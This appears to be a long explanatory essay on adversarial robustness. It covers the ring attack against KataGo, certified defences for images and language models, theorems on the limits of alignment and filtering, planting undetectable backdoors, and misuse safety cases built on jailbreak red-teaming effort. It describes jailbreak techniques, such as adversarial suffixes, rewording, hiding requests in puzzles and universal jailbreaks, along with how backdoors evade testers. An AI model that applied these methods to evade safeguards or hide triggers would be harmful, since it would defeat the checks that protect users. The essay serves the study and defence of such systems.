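Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. These people were mostly trying to play good Go, so their many losses were weak evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent willing to play badly to win.

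Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the ring strategy to beat several more programs.

### Three defences and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the win rate of that attacker only. A version of the attacker trained further against the new defence won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo searched more in these games than in the earlier 50.

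Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence after another year of training, along with two of their own:

- Extra positions: KataGo's developer kept adding examples of the ring attack to its training.
- Repeated rounds: Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated the process for nine rounds.
- A different network: They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

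The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Cost" is the computing power used to train the new attacker, as a share of that used for the defended program.

| Defence | Earlier attackers | New attacker, 4,096 visits | New attacker, 65,536 visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions | 0% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | low single digits | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | not listed | 78% | 467% |

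The figure for the computing power used to attack the transformer looks high because the transformer's training was short and the figure includes the original attacker's training. Adapting that attacker took less computing power than training the transformer.

Most of the new attackers still used rings, with different shapes or different stones inside. Amateurs defend against all of them in the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring in time, but KataGo's training on one version didn't carry over reliably to the next. The transformer's losses are also evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. One attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repetition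 prevented KataGo from recapturing.

The experiments also show that a failed attack can make a program look safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the program from the repeated rounds. It won 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker in the table won 59% at 4,096 visits, so a developer who had seen only the separate attacker's results might have wrongly concluded that moderate search made the program safe. The last attacker also beat three earlier versions of the program that had seemed harder to beat than the final one. Tseng and colleagues think the attackers trained against those versions had simply got stuck.

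One measure of robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games. Testers can establish only an upper bound on this, since somebody may find a method that needs less. Testing with a trained attacker may therefore underestimate how badly the system can lose and overestimate the computing power needed to beat it, and both errors make the system look safer than it is.

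The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because resisting any fixed attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck is finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their repeated rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while attackers study it.

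Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a later defence only against the original attacker, which is an easier test than facing a new attacker trained against it. Their paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This network lost 24% of its games to the original attacker, while their purely convolutional network lost 70%. Each network played 720 games from the same 24 openings, and the stated margin of about three percentage points was calculated as if the games were independent. KataGo's first patch had done better than the combined network against the same attacker.

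### Opponents the system has not met

Developers can also ask how a system copes with unfamiliar opponents who aren't trying to make it fail. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using small racing drones that reach 22 metres per second. The drones trained in simulation, four to a race. The opponents were earlier versions of the learning program 75% of the time, and otherwise came from a "league" of 20 fixed programs. Four of these had learned to fly fast without taking account of other drones, and the other sixteen came from groups that learned together.

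The drones that had learned together were worse at avoiding unfamiliar opponents, which a test with only their training partners would have missed. They avoided one another almost perfectly because each had settled on a different line around the course. When Geles and colleagues raced each of these programs against copies of itself, the drones completed an average of only about 60% of the race before a crash.

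In 64,000 simulated drone races with 1,000 different line-ups, league training produced the highest completion rate of the five methods tested, and its laps were only 0.03 seconds slower than those of the fastest method. In real races, three league-trained drones at a time flew against a Swiss national champion. The drones completed 92% of the course on average and the champion 58%, though he flew only four such races. One league-trained drone also finished all five of its one-on-one races against him, despite a mid-air contact in one. With only five races, the 95% upper bound on its chance of crashing is still 45%.

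League-trained drones performed worse when races were more crowded than in training. Against copies of themselves, they completed about 90% of the course with four drones in the race and 56% with eight. Across all race sizes tested, they crashed 23% of the time, compared with 78% for drones that had trained alone.

All these racing figures are averages over the opponents that Geles and colleagues chose, whereas robust safety depends on the system's lowest average result against any single opponent in the class. If a pool contained 999 ordinary Go players and the ring attacker, KataGo's losses to the attacker would lower its average win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

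The pool was also fairly similar to the training league. Its programs came from the five training methods in the comparison, two of which had supplied the league's fixed opponents. Geles and colleagues didn't train any opponent to make a league-trained drone crash. Such an opponent might do far more damage than an ordinary racer, especially if its own destruction didn't count against it.

### From Go to language models

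Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been one of the easier settings for robustness. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponents have few legal moves, and it trains against opponents that always try to beat it. Robustness and ordinary skill should also go together in Go, whereas a chatbot can avoid every harmful reply by refusing every request. But the program from the repeated rounds lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from, so this defence weakened its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

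Win rates against KataGo don't predict how often a jailbreak will work on a language model. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues mainly suspect self-play among the remaining possible causes, but language models learn largely from text that people have written. The lesson about testing has more direct support, since Nasr and colleagues also broke language-model defences that had resisted fixed attacks.

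Exploitability is harder to define for a language model than for a Go program. The rules of Go determine who won, but someone testing a language model has to choose a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded, as well as the class of attackers to consider. A trained attacker's success rate is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst case only if the judge doesn't flag harmless replies as harmful.

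Researchers have nevertheless applied search methods from games to language models. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, first looked for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. His method divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each area the ball can be in, keeps the situations in which the program does worst compared with a reference player. He then used a related method to evolve many kinds of harmful prompt for language models. Keeping varied attacks reduces the risk that a search will settle on one trick, as most of the Go attackers did, but it covers only the kinds of variety the researcher thought to include.

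Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't require knowing the best response. They call a system human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at any point and, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally do substantially better. KataGo fails because an amateur could save the ring. The model in the earlier example, which approved a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV, would also fail, because a recruiter who saw that line probably wouldn't obey it. The standard is weaker than robust safety because a system can meet it and still fall for tricks that also fool people.

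## Certified guarantees for neural networks and their limits

A trained attacker can reveal failures in a system but can't rule out worse ones. A certificate guarantees that no adversary in a stated class can cause a failure. In protocol verification, such guarantees come from a proof about the program, but neural networks are much harder to reason about. As of 2019, exact methods for determining whether a small change to a picture would alter a network's answer had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Approximate methods scaled further, but not to networks that can classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

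*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids the difficulty of analysing the network directly by building a new classifier around it and proving a robustness guarantee for that classifier.

### Adding noise and counting votes

The adversary in this setting takes a picture x and adds a small change δ. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and the size of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to alter 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

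Randomized smoothing has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the answers. The smoothed classifier gives the most common one.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
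4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 1.5. The theorem guarantees that no change to the input smaller than R alters the smoothed classifier's answer.

To see why, suppose that p is 0.933 and the adversary shifts the picture by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ too. The network gave the winning answer on at least 93.3% of the old cloud, and the adversary wants it to do so on less than half of the new one. The worst case is a network that gives the winning answer everywhere on the near side of a flat boundary, 1.5σ from the original picture in the direction of the shift, and another answer beyond it. A shift of less than 1.5σ leaves the centre of the cloud on the near side, so the winning answer keeps its majority.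 Cohen and colleagues prove that no other network with the same p could do worse. They also prove that the radius R cannot be larger without further knowledge of the network, because the network with the flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R.

### Why sampling is enough here

In step 3, the defender samples noise to estimate a single number, the probability of the winning answer around the original picture. The theorem uses that number to reach a conclusion that covers every small enough change δ, so nobody has to sample adversaries.

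In the earlier tests of language models, harmless results on one source of prompts bounded the harm on another only under an assumption linking the two, which the test couldn't check. Smoothing also needs a link, between the noise around x and the noise around x + δ, but the defender knows both distributions exactly, so the link can be proved. It holds for any network, including one trained maliciously.

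The defender has to draw fresh noise that the adversary can't predict, because an adversary who knew which noisy copies the defender would use could search for a change that fools the network on them.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample. Cohen and colleagues set this chance to at most 0.1%. If a service accepted a 0.1% chance of error on every request, an adversary who tried 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of benefiting from at least one error. But with 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, lowering the chance of error per certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.77.

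Certifying a large radius takes many more noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer on all n copies, the calculation for a test with no failures gives p = 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5 and n = 100, p is 0.933 and R is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The table continues the calculation for the same σ.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
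| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.17 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples makes the radius about 2.5 times as large. The true radius could be unlimited, since the network might give this answer to every picture, but we can't establish that from the sample. Disagreement among the answers reduces the radius more than a small sample does. If 1% of 100,000 noisy copies get a different answer, the radius falls from 1.91 to about 1.14.

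### Half the photographs

Cohen and colleagues ran the certification on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 100,000 noisy copies of each, which took 110 seconds per photograph. They trained networks on noisy pictures with different values of σ and reported the best one for each radius. "Certified" is the share of photographs for which the answer was correct and no change up to that radius could alter it. "Ordinary" is the same classifier's accuracy without an attack.

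| Radius | Ordinary | Certified | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls.

Each certificate covers every small change to its photograph, including the worst case, but the share of photographs that get a certificate, 49%, is an average estimated from a test set. An adversary who can choose which photograph to alter will choose one of the 51% without a certificate.

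In practice, the classifier also has to estimate the majority from a sample, and it abstains when the vote is too close. An adversary who stays within the radius can't change the majority answer, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the adversary can bring the majority's share of the vote close to half and make the classifier abstain often. If abstaining is itself harmful, as it might be in a car, the certificate doesn't rule out that harm.

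### Erasing text and checking what remains

It is impossible to add a small amount of noise to a word, so text needs a different method. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common kind of jailbreak, in which the attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. A program optimises the string until the model complies. These strings often look like gibberish, and some are only 20 tokens long.

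The erase-and-check method uses a filter that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

The guarantee holds because, if the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the system rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added.

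There are far too many possible strings of 20 tokens to test, but the defender can cover them all with 21 filter checks. The method also gives a stronger guarantee than a majority vote among the shortened versions, which with d = 20 could not guarantee anything for more than ten added tokens. A vote has to prevent added tokens from changing the label in either direction, but attackers want a harmful prompt to look harmless and have little reason to want the reverse. Kumar and colleagues can therefore label a prompt harmful if the filter flags any version of it.

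The cost depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. If the added tokens can form one block anywhere in the prompt, the system has to try erasing every block. If they can be scattered, it has to try every set of up to d tokens. For a prompt of 35 tokens, of which the attacker may have added 20, the numbers of checks are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
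| In one block anywhere | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 29 billion |

Kumar and colleagues therefore tested only small numbers of scattered tokens. With their faster filter, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

More checks also mean more false alarms, because part of a harmless prompt can look harmful, as "How do I kill a guard in this video game?" does without its last four words. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts.

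### The filter behind the guarantee

If the filter catches a given share of a set of unattacked prompts, the theorem guarantees that erase-and-check catches at least that share when the same prompts are attacked. The guarantee against every adversary therefore depends on the filter's average accuracy on unattacked prompts, which the defender can only estimate from a sample.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The first was Llama 2, an open language model, which they asked whether each prompt was harmful. It recognised 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. The guarantee does not cover the 8% it missed, and an attacker using one of those prompts may not need to add any adversarial text. The second filter, a small classifier trained on 400 of the AdvBench prompts, recognised all of the remaining 120. If those 120 were an independent sample of requests like those in AdvBench, the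 95% upper bound on the classifier's miss rate for such requests would be about 2.5%. Neither filter's result is evidence about kinds of harm that AdvBench leaves out.

Without erasing, the small classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero when an attack program optimised 12 added tokens against it. With erasing, the theorem guarantees that its rate on those 120 requests stays at 100% for any added string up to the limit, including strings from attack programs not yet written.

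Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster method that checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of the prompts from their attack program, in under 0.03 seconds each. But the method has no certificate, because the random check might skip the one version with the whole attack removed.

### Certificates for a few changed tokens

Erase-and-check covers added tokens, but an attacker can also replace words in the request itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to this case. One version hides each token of the prompt with probability β before a detector judges whether the prompt is harmful. Repeating this many times gives the average detection rate p.

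If an attacker changes d tokens, there is a probability β^d that the system happens to hide all of them. The detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In all other cases, the worst assumption is that the attacker wins. So

> detection rate under attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

The formula shows why these guarantees are small. Suppose the detector is perfect (p = 1) and the system rejects a prompt if the detection rate is at least one half. The system then has to hide about 80% of the prompt to tolerate three changed tokens, 90% to tolerate six, and about 97% to tolerate 20. Hiding 97% of a 35-token prompt leaves about one token, which is too little for any detector to classify the prompt accurately.

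A version that replaces tokens with random ones gives somewhat better results. With GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certified AdvBench prompts against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, and an attacker who could change only an area at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41. Both averages are well below the length of a 20-token attack string. As with images, the bound for a detector that gives graded scores is the best possible if the defender knows only the average detection rate, so better certificates would have to use some knowledge of how the detector works.

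The same paper shows how misleading the results of an attack can be without a certificate to compare them with. Chen and colleagues attacked three open models with a program that had full access to the models and their defences. Under attack, four defences without randomness refused at most 2% of 50 harmful prompts, while defences that randomly changed the prompt still refused between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues don't believe the randomized defences are that robust. The program could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a detector classify a harmful request as harmless, so strings that defeat these defences probably exist. They think the randomness mainly made the program worse at finding them. The true robustness of these defences lies somewhere in the wide gap between the small certified radius and the large measured robustness.

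Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the developer's own instructions visible and hide a random part of the user's text. They also train the model to judge prompts from fragments, which should raise p. In their tests, the success rate of an optimised attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This figure describes the attacks they tried, and the certificate itself has a problem. They certify a prompt if the leading answer's share of the votes exceeds the other answer's by more than

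> 1 − 2P₀,

where P₀ is the probability that the system hides every changed token. Suppose that the system shows 19 of a prompt's 20 tokens and the attacker changes one. P₀ is then 1/20, so a lead of more than 90 percentage points is enough. A model that judges 96% of the unattacked copies correctly has a lead of 92 points and gets the certificate. But 95% of the copies now show the changed token, and if it happens to be one that fools the model, nearly the whole vote changes. The reasoning behind Chen and colleagues' formula gives 2 − 2P₀ instead. With that condition, a system that shows 5 of 20 tokens and gets 98% of the votes right can tolerate two changes, and one that shows 10 can't tolerate any.

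The paper also calls its certificate deterministic, although the algorithm estimates the votes from a sample, usually with a 0.1% chance of error.

### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

Other certificates don't cover every change of a given size. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's replies. Its certificate assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In its experiments, attack success rates declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead makes the weaker assumption that an attack with k or more changed characters still works with probability at most ε. It then derives a new guarantee using measurements of two known attack methods.

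The new guarantee is more realistic, but it covers only attacks that are as fragile as the ones measured. Only testing can show whether a future attack is that fragile, and an adaptive attacker has every reason to look for one that isn't. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes another defence in this family, which disrupts the prompt and then tries to repair it, and claims both a guarantee and good results against adaptive attacks. The first thing to check about any such claim is what the theorem assumes about the attacker.

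### Rewording the request

Many jailbreaks contain no added string that a defence could erase. The attacker asks for the same information as part of a story, or splits the request across several innocent-looking messages. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources against six defences on six open models. The prompts were written in fluent language and were not adapted to the defences.

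Erase-and-check had the same attack success rate however many tokens it erased. Changing random characters, as SmoothLLM does, made some attacks more successful. A filter for statistically unusual text detected nothing in 3,000 trials. A monitor that checked whole conversations for signs of harm missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

None of this contradicts the theorem behind erase-and-check, because the theorem doesn't cover adversaries who reword the prompt. When a reworded prompt doesn't contain the original request, erasing parts of it can't recover that request.

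Distance in tokens is a poor measure of distance in meaning. A paraphrase may change every token and ask for the same thing, while adding one word to "how to make a bomb" can produce a question about bath bombs. Pixel distance works better for images, since a picture with tiny changes to its pixels nearly always shows the same object. Song and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people need. A certificate against two changed tokens succeeds at verification but does much less well at validation, because people need protection against every prompt that asks for the harmful thing, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that set.

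### Behaviour that training makes rare

Researchers have also proved limits on what certain kinds of defence can achieve. Each proof relies on assumptions, which matter as much as those behind a certificate.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what happens when training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text. With a small probability α the text comes from a badly behaved source, and otherwise from a well-behaved one. The longer the prompt, the more evidence it gives about which source would have produced it, and the model continues accordingly:

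After the prompt, the odds of the bad source are α/(1 − α) multiplied by how many times likelier the prompt is under the bad source than under the other source.

Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as likely under the bad source. After six sentences the odds are about even, and after eight they favour the bad source by 100 to 1. If further training reduces α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer gives little protection against someone who can write long prompts.

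The result requires α to be above zero and the two sources to remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence can add evidence. A real model may not behave like such a mixture. The theorem doesn't apply if the behaviour is absent or if nothing in a prompt makes it more likely. It also doesn't rule out limiting the length of prompts as a defence. And it covers only the model, so ordinary software that controls the model's tools can still prevent a bad action that the model attempts.

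### Backdoors that no test can find

In the toy example with a million inputs, a tester could find the one bad input by trying them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a fault from any tester with realistic computing power.

The first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a component to the network that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the network gives whatever answer the trainer wants. The trainer can slightly change almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the unaltered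 one. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of tests gives the tester a realistic chance of doing this.

An expert who inspects the weights might notice a signature checker. Even someone who has the weights and the training data cannot detect the second construction, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for some simple learning methods. In the main method, the trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem is hard, as cryptographic proofs usually do.

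No efficient test can therefore tell every robust classifier from one whose answers the trainer can change at will. This is a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust. The result doesn't show that large language models contain such backdoors, or that the invisible kind can be built into them. A buyer could also prevent the tampering in the second construction by choosing the random numbers.

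Smoothing can also protect against some backdoors. Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about the network being smoothed, so it holds even if that network has a backdoor. If the trigger is a change smaller than the certified radius, it can't alter the smoothed answer. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar defence, which replaces a suspect model's output with an average over points near the input. The buyer never learns whether the original network had a backdoor, but doesn't need to know if the trigger is small. A trigger larger than the radius may still work.

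### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a language model and make the filter much smaller than the model to save money and time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this arrangement has a weakness that no filter design can remove.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, it is easy to make harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Their method draws on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that reading it takes a minimum amount of computation. If a model can do that much computation but its filter can't, an attacker can hide a request from the filter that the model can still read. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's output takes too much computation. Both results rest on standard kinds of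 cryptographic assumption.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't cover every model. A particular model might be unable to solve the puzzle, or might refuse to act on what it finds inside. The theorem also assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. It doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, a filter that examines the model's internal states while it works, or training the model itself to refuse. Each of these options requires more resources than a small filter. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't be enough on their own, which is a stronger claim than saying that small filters will sometimes fail.

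The theorem is consistent with erase-and-check because the erase-and-check certificate covers only requests that the attacker leaves intact, and locking a request inside a puzzle is a kind of rewording.

### Programs that no checker can decide

The oldest limit applies to software in general. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we add a final instruction to any program whose steps are harmless, and that instruction sends the user's inbox to a stranger. The new program is unsafe exactly when the old one stops. A checker that could always decide whether a program is safe could then decide whether any program stops, so no such checker exists.

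Strictly speaking, this doesn't apply to a language model on its own. A model with a fixed limit on input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. The obstacle is their enormous number. An agent that can write files and run programs with no time limit is closer to Turing's case.

By the theorem, no checker can give a correct verdict on every program. A checker can still work if it rejects some safe programs, as Gordon and Jeffrey's type system does, and designers can choose to write only programs that such a checker can accept.

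*Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of programs that send each other messages and sometimes make random choices. It proves that no algorithm can decide for every such group whether it communicates safely, because the programs can imitate a simple machine whose behaviour is known to be undecidable. To get around this, the paper describes each program by a type that records which messages it may send and with what probabilities, but leaves out the data. Checking a program against its type is decidable, and the types together form a finite model that ordinary software can search.

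In one example, a worker switches a counter between counting up and counting down. The counter has no upper limit, so the system has infinitely many states. Each switch to counting down has a 10% chance of leaving the programs stuck forever, and each switch to counting up has a 20% chance of ending the run successfully. The types don't include the counter's value, so the analysis has to allow for any choice that depends on it. It guarantees that the programs avoid getting stuck with probability at least 9/14, or about 64%. This holds for all such choices and for any order in which the programs run, as long as each program keeps getting a turn.

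The figure fits a worst case in which the two kinds of switch alternate, beginning with a switch to counting down. If x is the chance of success from the start, then

> x = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8x), which gives x = 0.18/0.28 = 9/14.

The real programs may do better, because their data may never lead to the worst sequence of choices. Junge and colleagues leave out the data, so they get a lower bound that a computer can calculate instead of the exact probability.

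## Safety cases for adversaries with limited resources

Certificates for language models cover only a few added or changed tokens, while real attackers can reword a request however they like. Developers therefore tend to claim that an adversary with certain resources and skills is unlikely to cause the bad event, which is weaker than claiming that no adversary can. Such an adversary might have a few months of spare time, $30,000 and no training in biology.

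### What cryptographers assume

Cryptographers weakened their claims in a similar way. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti, 2024) explains that real protocols are almost never perfectly secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them. In one example, Alice commits to a bit, 0 or 1, without revealing it yet. She stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. To commit to 0 she sends this string, and to commit to 1 she sends it combined with a public random string. An attacker with unlimited time can list every string that the seeds could produce and check whether Alice's message is among them. If the seed has 128 bits, the list has about 3.4 × 10^38 entries, and checking a trillion of them per second would take about 10^19 years.

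The security claim for such a protocol has three parts:

- It covers only attackers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. Here n is the length of the seed.
- It assumes that a stated problem is hard. Here the problem is telling Alice's stretched string from a truly random one.
- It allows the attacker a small advantage, which must eventually shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows.

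Künnemann and colleagues adapted robust compilation along these lines and used a proof tool to check parts of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections.

For AI safeguards, the hard problem would be finding a prompt that gets past them. In both cryptography and AI safety, people believe a problem is hard largely because capable people have tried to solve it and failed. But cryptographers have studied some of their problems for decades, while an AI developer may change its safeguards several times a year. Skilled attackers also usually get past AI safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his red team at AISI has broken every model it has tested.

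Developers also have no equivalent of n. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the attacker's list and adds almost no work for Alice. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This is a large improvement, but six extra bits would have made the attacker's list 64 times longer. A developer can make a filter stricter, but it will then block more harmless requests. Without a hard problem to rely on, developers have to measure how much effort an attack takes.

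### From attack effort to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They argue that the safeguarded assistant doesn't increase the expected harm by more than a set threshold.

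Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to as many as they can. They may reword a request, split it into parts or buy a jailbreak on the black market. They may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice needs answers in a particular order. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

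Account bans would interrupt red-teaming, so the developer measures their effect separately. A red-teamer whose account would have been banned keeps working, and the developer adds to their total the time it would take to get a new account. A second team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The developer then needs a model of how attackers behave. Let a be the number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how much time attackers are willing to spend, and let p(t) be the chance of success after time t. Then

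> risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without it. The difference is the uplift. (Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk without the assistant contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant.)

The red team's results determine p for the safeguarded assistant. If an attacker makes Q requests per day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes extra time E(r), then

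> p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant, but takes longer to reach each point. Experts estimate the other inputs, partly from tests of what the model can do without safeguards.

### A small version of the model

The following numbers are invented:

- Each year 64 people start a harmful project, and half of those still working give up every 30 days.
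- Finishing takes 180 days without the assistant and 60 days with an unprotected one.
- Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and a success causes £100 million of damage.
- A project that uses the assistant needs two requests a day, or 120 in all.
- Getting past the safeguards takes four hours per request.

With an eight-hour working day, the safeguards add 60 days to the project.

| | Days needed | People who finish | Successes per year | Expected damage per year |
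|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 1 | 0.1 | £10 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 16 | 1.6 | £160 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 120 | 4 | 0.4 | £40 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from £150 million to £30 million. If the developer's threshold is £50 million, the assistant passes.

If getting past the safeguards takes two hours per request and everything else stays the same, the uplift is £70 million and the assistant fails. If it takes eight hours, the project lasts 180 days, as long as it would without the assistant, so the uplift is zero.

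In these calculations, the attacker has to defeat the safeguards again for every request. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work, because it turns almost any harmful question into a prompt that the model will answer. If an attacker can find one in seven hours and keep using it, the safeguards add less than a day to the project. The uplift is then about £147 million, nearly as high as with no safeguards. Even if a novice needed 70 hours to find one, the uplift would be about £121 million.

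### Hours, dollars and universal jailbreaks

Seven hours is a realistic figure for experts. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, and a model released six months later in just over seven hours. The time also depends on the kind of harm. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted work by developers, such as adding separate filters, and little of it to models becoming more capable.

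AISI has also found weaknesses in tests of the most heavily protected subjects. Its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

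Anthropic reported a different result for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that these safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. It still expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and aimed to make finding one very expensive. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, adds that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

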